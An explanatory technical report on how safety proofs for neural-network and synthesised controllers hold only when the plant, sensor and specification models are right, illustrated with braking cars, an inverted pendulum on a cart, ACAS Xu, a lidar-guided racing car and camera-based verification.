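# How learned and synthesised controllers cope with wrong models and wrong specifications

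## What does a safety guarantee for a learned controller promise?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and computes commands for the motors, brakes or rudder, many times a second. Car cruise control and aircraft autopilots are examples. Engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*. For a car, the plant includes the tyres, the brakes and the weight of the passengers. The plant, sensors and controller form a *closed loop*, in which each command changes how the car moves, the sensors measure the new motion, and the next command depends on those measurements.

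A survey of the field by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describes the loop with three functions, which in slightly simplified form are:

- plant: xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)
- sensors: yₖ = h(xₖ, eₖ)
- controller: uₖ = π(yₖ)

Here x is the state (for a car, its position and speed), u the command, y the sensor reading, w a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and e the sensor noise. The index k counts time steps. Engineers know π exactly because it is software, but they have to estimate f and h. Their estimate is called the *nominal model*.

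A *learned controller* is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes from training, often in a simulator. A *synthesised controller* is computed by an algorithm, from a model and a formal statement of the task, to fulfil the task in that model. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verification tool, also uses "synthesis" for trained networks. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of safety, because a synthesised controller does its task in the model by construction, while a learned one has to be checked. For model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward without a model of the plant, Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees as "none intrinsic".

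### A promise with an "if" in it

The precise statement of what a system must do or avoid is its *specification*. A safety guarantee ties a controller to a specification, and one notation shows exactly what the tie consists of. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, work with statements of this shape:

initial conditions → [(controller; plant)*] safe

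The arrow means "if … then", the semicolon "followed by", and the star "any number of times". The square brackets mean that every state the program inside them can reach has the property written after them. They come from a logic set out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012). The whole line therefore means that if the initial conditions hold, the result is safe however often the controller acts and the plant responds.

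The word "plant" in that line stands for a set of equations. In the cruise-control problem that Teuber and colleagues use as their running example, the car in front drives at constant speed for ever, so the equations don't cover a front car that brakes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 overview, likewise describes neural-network control systems with a specification that ranges over the states of a plant model. Every guarantee therefore means that this controller meets this specification if the world behaves as the model allows.

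Engineers can make a guarantee cover more conditions by collecting model errors and outside disturbances in the term w and proving safety for every w within some bound. The set of permitted deviations is called an *uncertainty set*. The guarantee no longer applies if a deviation falls outside this set.

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 m away. In the model, the controller takes 0.5 s to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 8 m/s every second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the reaction and another 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking. It therefore stops after 35 m, 5 m short of the obstacle, and this calculation is a valid safety proof.

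### How engineers obtain a guarantee

Real plants rarely yield to two lines of arithmetic. Five methods do most of the work, and they differ in how much they cover.

| Method | Behaviours covered | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | All that the model allows | Usually a fixed window, often of seconds |
| Barrier functions | All that the model allows | No time limit |
| Theorem proving over hybrid programs | All that the model allows | No time limit |
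| Synthesis from temporal logic | All that the model allows | Usually no time limit |
| Statistical testing | The sampled runs, plus a probability for further runs of the same kind | The length of a run |

A *reachable set* contains every state that the closed loop can enter from given starting states. If the braking car starts at any speed from 19 to 20 m/s, it stops between 32 and 35 m down the road in the model, and that interval is the part of the reachable set that matters. With a neural network in the loop, tools generally cannot compute the set exactly, so they compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe in the model. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because the exact set may still contain none. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the network's outputs influence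 its inputs at the next step, so the overestimate compounds over time. This is the main reason for the short time windows.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six verification tools on twelve benchmark problems in *Closing the Loop*. Their own tool, CLIPPER, handled ten, proving six of the eight specifications that hold and computing reachable sets for the four problems whose specifications fail. The runner-up handled eight. No tool handled a five-second flight of a quadrotor drone with twelve state variables. CLIPPER proved the cruise-control problem in half a second of computing, but the proof covers only five seconds of driving. It also assumes that the lead car starts 79 to 100 m ahead and holds a single fixed braking command, and that no disturbance acts on either car. The benchmark advances the physics in steps of a tenth of a second, and Platzer cautions that such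 approximations give limited information about what happens between steps.

A *barrier function* does away with the clock. It is a function B of the state that is non-negative in the safe region and that the controller keeps non-negative. The usual condition is that B never falls faster than −αB, for some positive constant α. On the edge of the region, where B = 0, it then cannot fall at all, and the system cannot cross. For the car, once it is braking, take

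B = d − v²/16

where d is the remaining distance and v the speed. This is the distance the car has in hand. While the brakes deliver 8 m/s², d shrinks at the rate v and v²/16 shrinks at exactly the same rate, so B stays at 5 m until the car stands still. One check of the condition over the whole safe region settles the matter for all future time.

Finding B is the hard part. Schoellig and colleagues write that barrier functions are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems in general and usually certify only part of the region that is truly safe. Reachability analysis that works backwards from the unsafe states can find the largest safe region and also guarantee safety without a time limit, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

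Once engineers have a candidate B, a machine can check it. The tool that Li and colleagues describe encloses each nonlinear step of the calculation between straight-line bounds, combines these into a guaranteed lower bound for the whole condition, and splits the region into smaller pieces wherever the bound is too loose to decide. A graphics processor works on tens of thousands of pieces at once. The tool returns "verified" or "falsified", or "unknown" if it runs out of time. It takes the model of the plant as an input.

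Theorem proving uses a more general model of the loop. A *hybrid system* mixes discrete steps, such as the controller's decisions, with continuous motion. A *hybrid program* describes such a system as program text, using assignments, tests and differential equations joined by sequence, choice and repetition. To prove the program safe for any number of rounds, one finds a property that holds at the start, that every round preserves, and that implies safety. For a braking car, one such property is that the gap is at least the stopping distance.

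A neural network contains too many numbers for a proof of this sort, so Teuber and colleagues start from a proven rule that permits a range of safe actions. They derive from it a condition on the network's inputs and outputs, then use a tool to check the network alone against that condition. If the network always stays within the rule, the rule's unlimited guarantee applies to it too. They applied this method to neural networks that advise pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. For an intruder in level flight, and excluding "clear of conflict" advice, they proved the networks safe after two of the eight possible previous advisories and found counterexamples after the other six. In one counterexample, the advice to a climbing aircraft switches to a descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. In a further, partial search, they allowed the intruder to climb or descend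 and found counterexamples even for the two proven cases. The two proofs are still valid, because they assumed level flight.

Checks on the network alone are the most mature part of this work and have had an annual contest since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report on the latest round, still says that network verification "remains an open problem". The organisers also had to tighten their rules because of a small model mismatch. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones, so a counterexample close to the boundary can appear or vanish depending on the software that evaluates it.

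*Temporal logic* adds words for time to ordinary logic, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always, the gap is positive" is a temporal specification, and so is "whenever a passenger presses stop, the car eventually stands still". A synthesis algorithm treats the formula as the rules of a game between the controller and its surroundings. Typically it divides the model's states into finitely many cells and lists the moves open to each side. For an "always" formula, it then works backwards from the losing positions and removes every position from which the surroundings can force a loss. The synthesised controller uses only moves that keep it among the remaining positions. If no starting position remains, no controller can win that game. The guarantee holds as long as the surroundings make only the listed moves, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out where the list has no such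 move.

Statistical testing requires no equations, only runs of the system or a simulator. If N independent runs produce no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, so 3,000 clean runs support a rate below one in a thousand. The claim applies to runs of the same length under the same mix of conditions. Platzer points out that no finite set of tests alone can show that every state of a plant is safe, since most plants have infinitely many possible states. For example, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship through random gusts. It did very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it was vulnerable to rare gusts.

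### When the road is wet

On a wet road, the same car brakes at only 5 m/s². The obstacle is still 40 m away and the controller still reacts in 0.5 s. The car travels the same 10 m before it brakes, then needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, for a total of 50 m. It has only 30 m left when it starts braking, so it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

The proof is valid, but its premise was false. With the weaker brakes, the barrier function B drops by 0.375 m for every metre travelled, so the 5 m margin is gone after about 13 m of braking, with the obstacle still almost 17 m away. Any braking above 6.7 m/s² would have stopped the car in time, so the proof tolerated some model error, but the wet road exceeded that tolerance.

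There are three distinct failures. The first is that the controller breaks the specification within the model. For example, if the software had taken a full second to react, the car would have needed 20 + 25 = 45 m to stop and would have hit the obstacle even on the dry road assumed in the model. The bad advisories to pilots in level flight are another example. Verification tools exist to find such faults.

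*Model mismatch* is any difference between the nominal model and the real system in its surroundings. It can come from a wet road, worn brake pads, delayed sensor readings, or a driver in front who does something the equations don't include.

The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the road is dry and the car stops 5 m short of the obstacle, as proved, but in the middle of a level crossing. The car has met its specification, which covered only the obstacle. *Specification mismatch* is a difference between the written specification and either what people need or what the simulator implements.

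Faster verification tools will detect more faults in the controller, but they cannot detect a wrong model or a wrong specification, because they take both as inputs. The rest of this report covers these two failures.

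## How can a small modelling error undo a guarantee?

The wet road cut the car's braking by more than a third, but far smaller errors can also stop a proof from being useful. Each control step starts where the last one ended, so an error of one centimetre changes the next sensor reading, the next command and every later state. Whether the error dies out or grows depends mostly on the closed loop.

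### How a one-step error grows

Let F be one full cycle of the real closed loop, taking the plant from one state to the next, and let F̂ be the same cycle in the nominal model with the same controller. Two numbers limit how far the real and modelled runs can drift apart.

- e, the one-step error, is the largest distance between F(x) and F̂(x) for any state x.
- L, the *Lipschitz constant* of the modelled loop, is the largest factor by which one cycle can stretch the distance between two states.

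Suppose both runs start from the same state, and let Eₖ be the distance between them after k steps. The gap after the next step has two parts:

xₖ₊₁ − x̂ₖ₊₁ = [F(xₖ) − F̂(xₖ)] + [F̂(xₖ) − F̂(x̂ₖ)]

The first bracket is new error, at most e. The second is the old gap after one more cycle of stretching, at most L·Eₖ. So Eₖ₊₁ ≤ e + L·Eₖ, and after T steps

E ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

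or simply eT if L = 1. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) proves the bound by the same induction, with L measured on the true dynamics instead of the model's. *SJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned prediction models, adds a term for a wrong starting state, which grows by the factor L^T. With a one-step error of 0.01 and a correct start, the limits are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
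|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | just under 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,378 |

The outer columns can describe the same plant with and without feedback. For example, the state of the plant xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + uₖ grows by a tenth at every step if no command opposes it, so L is 1.1 without feedback. The controller uₖ = −0.2xₖ reduces L to 0.9, and the error can then never exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. A safety proof with a margin of 0.1 therefore remains valid despite this modelling error, however long the system runs. Without feedback, the same modelling error can exceed that margin within eight steps.

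Not every task allows an L below 1. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes L above 1 as normal in chaotic systems and in robot manipulation with a lot of contact, where a tiny shift can decide whether a finger touches an object.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes that every step has the largest error and the strongest stretching found anywhere, and that all the errors push the same way. If the errors were independent and as often positive as negative, 50 errors of 0.01 with L = 1 would typically add up to about 0.07, far less than the bound of 0.5. But many modelling errors are systematic. Worn brakes, for example, are weak at every step. If a plant follows xₖ₊₁ = 1.1xₖ + 0.01 and the model leaves out the 0.01, the gap between them reaches the bound exactly.

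L can also be misleadingly large. In a stable loop with several state variables, L can exceed 1 because a disturbance may grow for a few steps before it fades. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* therefore measures how much disturbances grow over several steps, and treats the result as a practical indicator rather than a certified constant.

### When the model gives probabilities

Many models predict a distribution over next states instead of a single next state. The natural measure of their error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let e now be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the real and modelled next-state distributions.

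Imagine running the real system and the model side by side from the same state. Because their distributions overlap by at least 1 − e, one can couple the random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − e. If they are still together, the same holds at the next step. They stay together for all T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T, and an event can come out differently only in runs where they have parted. The probability of any event over T steps therefore differs by at most

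1 − (1 − e)^T

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proved this for every property that can be decided within T steps, such as "no collision so far". For e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.63. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. If its model gives a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 for that time, the bound allows a true probability of up to 63%. The bound guarantees that modelling error adds no more than another 1 in 10,000 only if e is at most about one in ten million.

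Nobody can improve this formula without knowing more about the system, because Bian and Abate give an example where the error is exactly as large as the formula allows. In their example, one process never reaches a certain state, while the other jumps there with probability e at every step. If the first process is the model, the second is reality and the state is a crash, then the probability of a crash after T steps is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^T. Later steps can't undo a crash, as the example requires. But the example also requires the whole error to favour the crash at every step. Most models are wrong by different amounts in different places, and some of their errors are on the safe side. In a weather model that Bian and Abate simplified to a finite number of states, the formula allowed an error of 0.003 in the probability of two rainy days in a row, but the actual error was 0.0004.

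The probabilistic bound also has a weakness when the model and the real system are both deterministic. If their predictions differ by a millimetre, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1 and the bound is useless, even though the error may be harmless. The bound with L is the right one for such systems.

### Two precedents from control theory

Control engineers met this problem in the 1970s, when a standard design was the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) regulator. It estimates the state of a linear plant from noisy measurements, then chooses the commands that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. It is optimal if the model is exact. A simpler version, which measures the full state directly, was already known to stay stable even if the actuator pushed only half as hard as modelled. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle,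 1978) showed that no such margin, however small, holds for all LQG regulators.

The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let m be the true strength of the actuator divided by its modelled strength, q the weight that the designer puts on errors, and σ the intensity of the disturbances that the designer expects. The loop is unstable as soon as

m > 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

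With q = σ = 1, an actuator 6% stronger than modelled is enough to destabilise the system. With both at 10,000, an error of 0.01% is enough. Raising q and σ therefore makes the design in this example more fragile, even though it asks for tighter control and allows for rougher conditions. Doyle remarks that engineers often raised them in the hope of making designs less sensitive. Many LQG regulators do have decent margins, but the proof that they are optimal doesn't guarantee those margins, so Doyle told designers to test them for each design.

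*Adaptive controllers* adjust their own parameters during operation and so need less knowledge of the plant. By 1980 several had stability proofs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) challenged an assumption that those proofs shared, that the designer knows the plant's *relative degree*, roughly the number of integrations between the command and the output. Real plants always have some fast extra dynamics, such as slight flexing or a lag in a motor, that break this assumption.

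Their test plant was simple. The model had one mode, which settles in about a second, and the real plant had two more, which die away about fifteen times faster. Most engineers would leave such modes out. Rohrs and colleagues found two routes to instability:

- At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign. When the reference signal contained that frequency, the adaptation kept amplifying it until the loop went unstable. At 8 radians per second the simulated loop stayed stable.
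- A persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, can make the parameters drift. The adaptation rule multiplies the output error by a measured signal and integrates the product. If both contain the same disturbance, the product has a non-zero average and the integral keeps growing. In one simulation the output seemed to have settled, while one parameter kept growing in magnitude until the loop failed.

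A smaller disturbance only delays the second failure, so testers can mistake a run that ends before the failure occurs for a success.

Karl Johan Åström disputed this diagnosis in a commentary printed after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He argued that a constant reference signal can determine only one parameter, but the algorithm was adjusting two, so they could drift. He proposed using a reference with enough low-frequency variation to determine both, and having the controller stop adapting when its data were poor. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such variation helps, but warned that the controller may still tolerate only an extremely small model error. On either account, the original proofs do not cover a plant with unmodelled dynamics. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, later gave a solution for linear plants whose states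 are all measurable, which keeps the parameters within a bounded region.

### Why training makes it worse

The two error bounds hold for every controller, trained or not. Training affects how close the real outcome comes to the worst case.

Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 controllers in a simulator whose scoring errors are random and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If all 1,000 are actually equally good, the one with the highest score will look about 16 points better than it is. This happens even though the simulator is unbiased, because choosing the highest score means choosing the controller whose score was overestimated most.

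Reinforcement learning repeats this selection over a huge number of small adjustments, and it can also change which states the system visits. If simulated tyres grip slightly too well in a hard skid, a policy trained for speed learns to skid because skidding earns extra reward. It then spends much of its time where the simulator is most wrong, so an average error measured over ordinary driving understates the error in those states. Synthesis has a related weakness, because a synthesised controller may use any move that is safe in the model, including moves with no safety margin.

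*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) limits how much performance is lost by choosing the policy that is best in the model instead of the one that is best in reality. The model may underestimate the value of the truly best policy, overestimate the value of the chosen one, or both. Each error is at most the bound on the error in a single fixed policy's estimated value, so the total loss is at most twice that bound.

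This guarantee can be very weak. Suppose the reward is between 0 and 1 at each step and each successive step counts 1% less, so that no policy can score above 100. If the one-step distributions are off by 0.01, Lobel and Parr's formula allows an error of about 50 points for a fixed policy. (The *simulation lemma*, the classic result that they improved, allows 99.) Doubling that error gives about 100 points, which is the whole range of possible scores, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

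When a model is learned from data, the error in a policy's predicted score depends on both the model's error on its training data and how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data, according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Training increases this departure almost by design. The survey also notes that the error grows with the square of the planning horizon, which is why some researchers run their learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

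Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, tested on hardware how training with a poor model affects a controller. They trained the same small neural network in two simulators to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart. The detailed simulator included friction and the inertia of the rotating parts. The other used a simplified textbook model that left these out and treated the motion as linear near the upright position. Training succeeded in both. The controller from the simplified model even balanced the pendulum in the detailed simulator, although the cart strayed slightly beyond its 20 cm limit.

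On the real cart, that controller failed in three of five runs. The pendulum fell within 5 seconds in one run, and the cart ran off the track in two others, after about 4 seconds and almost 30 seconds. In the remaining two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly even though nobody had touched it. The controller from the detailed model kept the pendulum up and recovered when the experimenters' taps tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

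Xu and Tran also simulated both controllers from 80,979 starting states:

| Controller trained on | Simulated in | Starts brought under control |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | Simplified model | 33% |
| Simplified model | Detailed model | 20% |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 57% |

The search for starting states worked outwards from ones that had succeeded, so the percentages are useful only for comparison. An engineer who had only the simplified model would have seen the 33% but not the 20%. A sensitivity analysis identified the missing friction on the cart as a likely cause. The evidence is limited, with five runs per controller and separately tuned training settings, and it can't show how much of the failure came from exploiting the simulator and how much from not accounting for friction. It does show that a controller can do well in simulation, and even decently in a second,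 better simulator, and still fail on real hardware.

### Rounding and compression

Even an exact model of the plant would leave out rounding in the computer that runs the controller. Rounding, which troubled the organisers of the network verification contest, also affects sensor readings and motor commands, and in a closed loop it can determine whether a design is safe.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) illustrates this with a robot that can only drive towards a wall. Every T seconds it may choose any speed v with v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p, where p is the distance left. In exact arithmetic the robot never hits the wall. But once it is at the wall, the only safe speed is exactly zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping further away only delays the collision, because small errors can move the robot forward in every cycle. The solution is to change the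 design so that the robot can reverse.

To find guarantees that a small error would undo, Teuber and colleagues treat control as a game. A player called Demon picks a command that the safety rule permits, then a player called Angel disturbs the reading or the command within a stated bound. A rule is robust if Demon always has a command that stays safe whatever Angel does. The rule for continuous cruise control from Teuber's earlier work failed this test. Its proof assumed that the car would brake at exactly its maximum rate when necessary, so any shortfall invalidated the proof. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule, proved the new one robust and verified the neural network against it. The verification took 9 minutes, compared with 2 for the old rule.

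When a network chooses between a few fixed actions, such as "brake" and "coast", even a tiny rounding error can flip its decision near the boundary between them, so the proof has to show that both choices are safe wherever a flip is possible. Teuber and colleagues proved this for a cruise controller with three actions and for the two collision-avoidance networks that the earlier work had proved safe in exact arithmetic. For the collision-avoidance networks, they also generated code whose rounding errors stay within the proved bound.

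Rounding errors are usually tiny. For a simple controller of the reversing robot, 32-bit arithmetic gave an error of at most 0.000005, and the proof allowed errors of up to 0.25. Engineers introduce a much larger implementation error when they replace the controller with an approximation.

The best-known case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table of turn advisories, then compressed it by a factor of about 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. The networks became a standard test for verification tools, but most studies checked only one decision at a time, for example that the networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the aircraft would stay apart.

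They made the conditions as favourable to the system as they could: sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They rounded the state to a grid, started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards in one-second steps to see whether any safe starting point led there. They usually took less than a minute to find a collision course that also occurred in the original system, without the rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees.

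Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the original table would also have allowed. At least one seems to result from a limit of the system's design, because the system did not respond to a fast intruder until it was too close for a slow aircraft to escape.

Random simulation would have found only a few of these cases. Among 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision. When the aircraft began at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after 32 minutes of computing. The proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs to the grid, so it would cover an aircraft only if that rounding step were installed.

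## What happens when the sensors do not behave as modelled?

Bak and Tran assumed that their aircraft had perfect sensors. According to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), research on verifying neural-network controllers has mostly studied networks that read the exact state. A real controller receives the sensor output y = h(x, e) instead, so a proof about it needs a model of h as well as of the plant.

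Some sensors are easy to model. A wheel-speed sensor's reading y is the true speed x plus a small error e, so engineers can write y = x + e and prove safety for every e within some bound. Cameras are harder, because no equation computes pixel values from the car's position, the light, the weather, the dirt on the lens and the paint on the road. It is also hard to specify which images a proof should cover, because that would require defining every array of pixels that looks like a road.

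A laser rangefinder, or *lidar*, sends out light and measures the distance to whatever reflects it back. Geometry predicts the reading well if the walls are matt, but a shiny surface can deflect the beam so that nothing returns, and the sensor then reports that the way is clear. It can overestimate the distance by metres, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. The error can also recur whenever the car passes the same spot, so it doesn't average out.

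### The racing car in the hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested how sensor errors affect verified controllers. They used an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car, in hallways with right-angled turns. A neural network read the lidar ten times a second and chose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. The throttle was constant, which gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

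Their model of the car had four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. Their lidar model computed each reading as the perpendicular distance to the wall divided by the cosine of the ray's angle from that perpendicular. Even without an error term, this model is hard for a verifier to handle. If a wall is 0.75 m away, a ray at 80 degrees reads 4.3 m and a ray at 81 degrees reads 4.8 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading produces about half a metre of uncertainty in the reading. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to account for both possibilities.

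A full scan has 1,081 rays, far more than the verification tool Verisig could handle, so Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve networks that read only 21 rays. They trained six with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DDPG and six with TD3, a later version that trains more stably. The specification required a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 seconds, long enough to take one turn. They split the starting range into slices half a centimetre wide and ran Verisig on each, using narrower slices where verification failed.

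Verisig proved ten of the twelve networks safe. For the other two, both trained with DDPG, it did not finish within ten hours even on slices a millimetre wide. Only about a tenth of the computing time was spent on the network, and the rest was spent on the models of the car and the lidar. In further trials with more lidar rays, Verisig handled at most 41, and with 41 it failed to finish two of the hundred slices.

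The researchers then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They tested each network in ten runs with most of the shiny surfaces covered and ten with them exposed. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (4) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| DDPG, not verified (2) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
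| TD3, verified (6) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| All (12) | 109 of 120 | 72 of 120 |

With the surfaces covered, 91% of runs were safe. The verified networks still crashed in 10 of their 100 runs, which Ivanov and colleagues put down to lidar faults that they couldn't eliminate. With the surfaces exposed, only 60% of runs were safe, and one verified network went from nine safe runs in ten to none. (An earlier preprint by Ivanov and colleagues gives figures that add up to 76 safe runs instead of 72, because it lists nine for a network that has five in the published version.)

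In the exposed hallway, the training algorithm predicted safety better than verification did. The TD3 networks, all of them verified, were safe in 83% of runs. Among the DDPG networks, the verified ones were safe in 35% of runs and the unverified ones in 40%. The verified networks from both algorithms were safe in 64% of runs overall, but this figure includes all the TD3 networks. The two unverified networks, one with eight safe runs and one with none, are too few for a firm comparison.

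To see whether missing rays could explain the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues used the simulator to delete five rays at random near the turn, a pattern they had seen in the hallway. They tested four networks this way, which were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. When driven in the exposed hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The fault was easy to simulate once someone had seen it, but it was harder to fix, because the training algorithms could not produce a network that coped with it. A proof would also be harder, because it would have to cover, at every step, all 20,349 ways to lose five of the 21 rays.

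### A generative model in place of the camera

Nobody can write down an equation for a camera, so one remedy is to train a network to imitate it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for an aircraft that taxis down a runway using a camera on its wing. The state is the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The controller's network estimates both from an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle.

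They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator and trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) on them. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a second network, which is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the second network classifies as real. Their generator took the two state variables and two *latent variables* as input. The latent variables are random numbers that represent everything else that can change the image, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

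Katz and colleagues then fed the generator's output straight into the controller. The combined network turns four numbers into a steering angle without needing a camera, so ordinary verification tools can handle it. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the possible steering angles in each, and computed where the aircraft could go next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from nearly any position if its heading is reasonably straight. From a heading within 10 degrees of straight, it also gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

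These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. To check how well those images represent real ones, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated image. The distances were small but rarely if ever zero, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images. Extending it to them requires assuming that the controller also steers safely on images similar to the generated ones. There is less evidence about images outside the training set, because the whole set came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables after finding that extreme values gave flawed images. This made the generator more realistic, but it also means that the designer partly chooses which images the proof covers.

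Latent variables have no physical meaning, so a verifier that allows for all their values may consider many images that no camera would produce. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed these variables in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. Their generator produces exactly one image per state, and they trained it so that the controller gives the same command for that image as for the true one. On four simulated tasks, the resulting bounds on how well the system meets its specification were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, with only one image per state, the generator cannot represent variation caused by fog or a low sun.

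Akinwande and colleagues put the variation back, but in physical terms. Their latent variables are quantities such as the lighting, each with a stated range, so a proof covers a known set of conditions. They also improved the verification procedure and tested it on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 × 32 pixels. The starting distances and speeds formed a grid of 10,000 cells:

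| Camera model | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, physical latent variables | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

No controller could prevent most of the failures, because even at full braking the modelled car slows by only 7.9 m/s every second, which is too little to avoid a collision from just under a third of the starting states. Akinwande and colleagues found that the greyscale GAN reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure, which makes the complete greyscale result less useful than it looks. The colour model is much more faithful, but some of its cells are undecided, mostly because the procedure had not reached them after 550 hours on a graphics processor.

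In five years, researchers have gone from tiny runway images to small colour road scenes, and have reduced the share of cases that their tools can't decide. They have made much less progress in connecting their models to real cameras. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models on simulated images, and state that no formal guarantee relates the model to the camera it replaces.

### Bounding the error instead of modelling the image

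A controller usually needs only a few numbers from an image, such as the distance to the car in front, and a proof can start from a bound on their error. Suppose a car at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, and its controller brakes fully when the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 30 m. Ignoring reaction time, the car still stops in time if the estimate is up to 5 m too long. An estimate that is too short only makes it brake earlier.

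A *perception contract* states such a tolerance for every state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates for each true state x. It must meet two conditions over some safe region R:

- Conformance: in every state x in R, and in every environment considered, the estimate from the real perception system is in M(x).
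- Correctness: from every state x in R, the next state is also in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

Together, correctness and conformance guarantee that the system stays in R forever. Correctness concerns only the controller and the plant, so engineers can prove it with the usual tools. Conformance must hold for every image the camera will ever take in the environments considered, so researchers can only check it on data. They have checked it for tasks including lane keeping and drone landing, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) covers further cases of automatic landing by camera.

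Miao and colleagues used the idea to correct a car's perception while it drives. They collected 5,000 pairs of true states and camera-based estimates from a driving simulator in 20 kinds of weather, then trained a network to invert the contract, so that it takes an estimate and returns a set of states that could have produced it. The car then acts as if the most dangerous state in that set were the true one. This keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and if a command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

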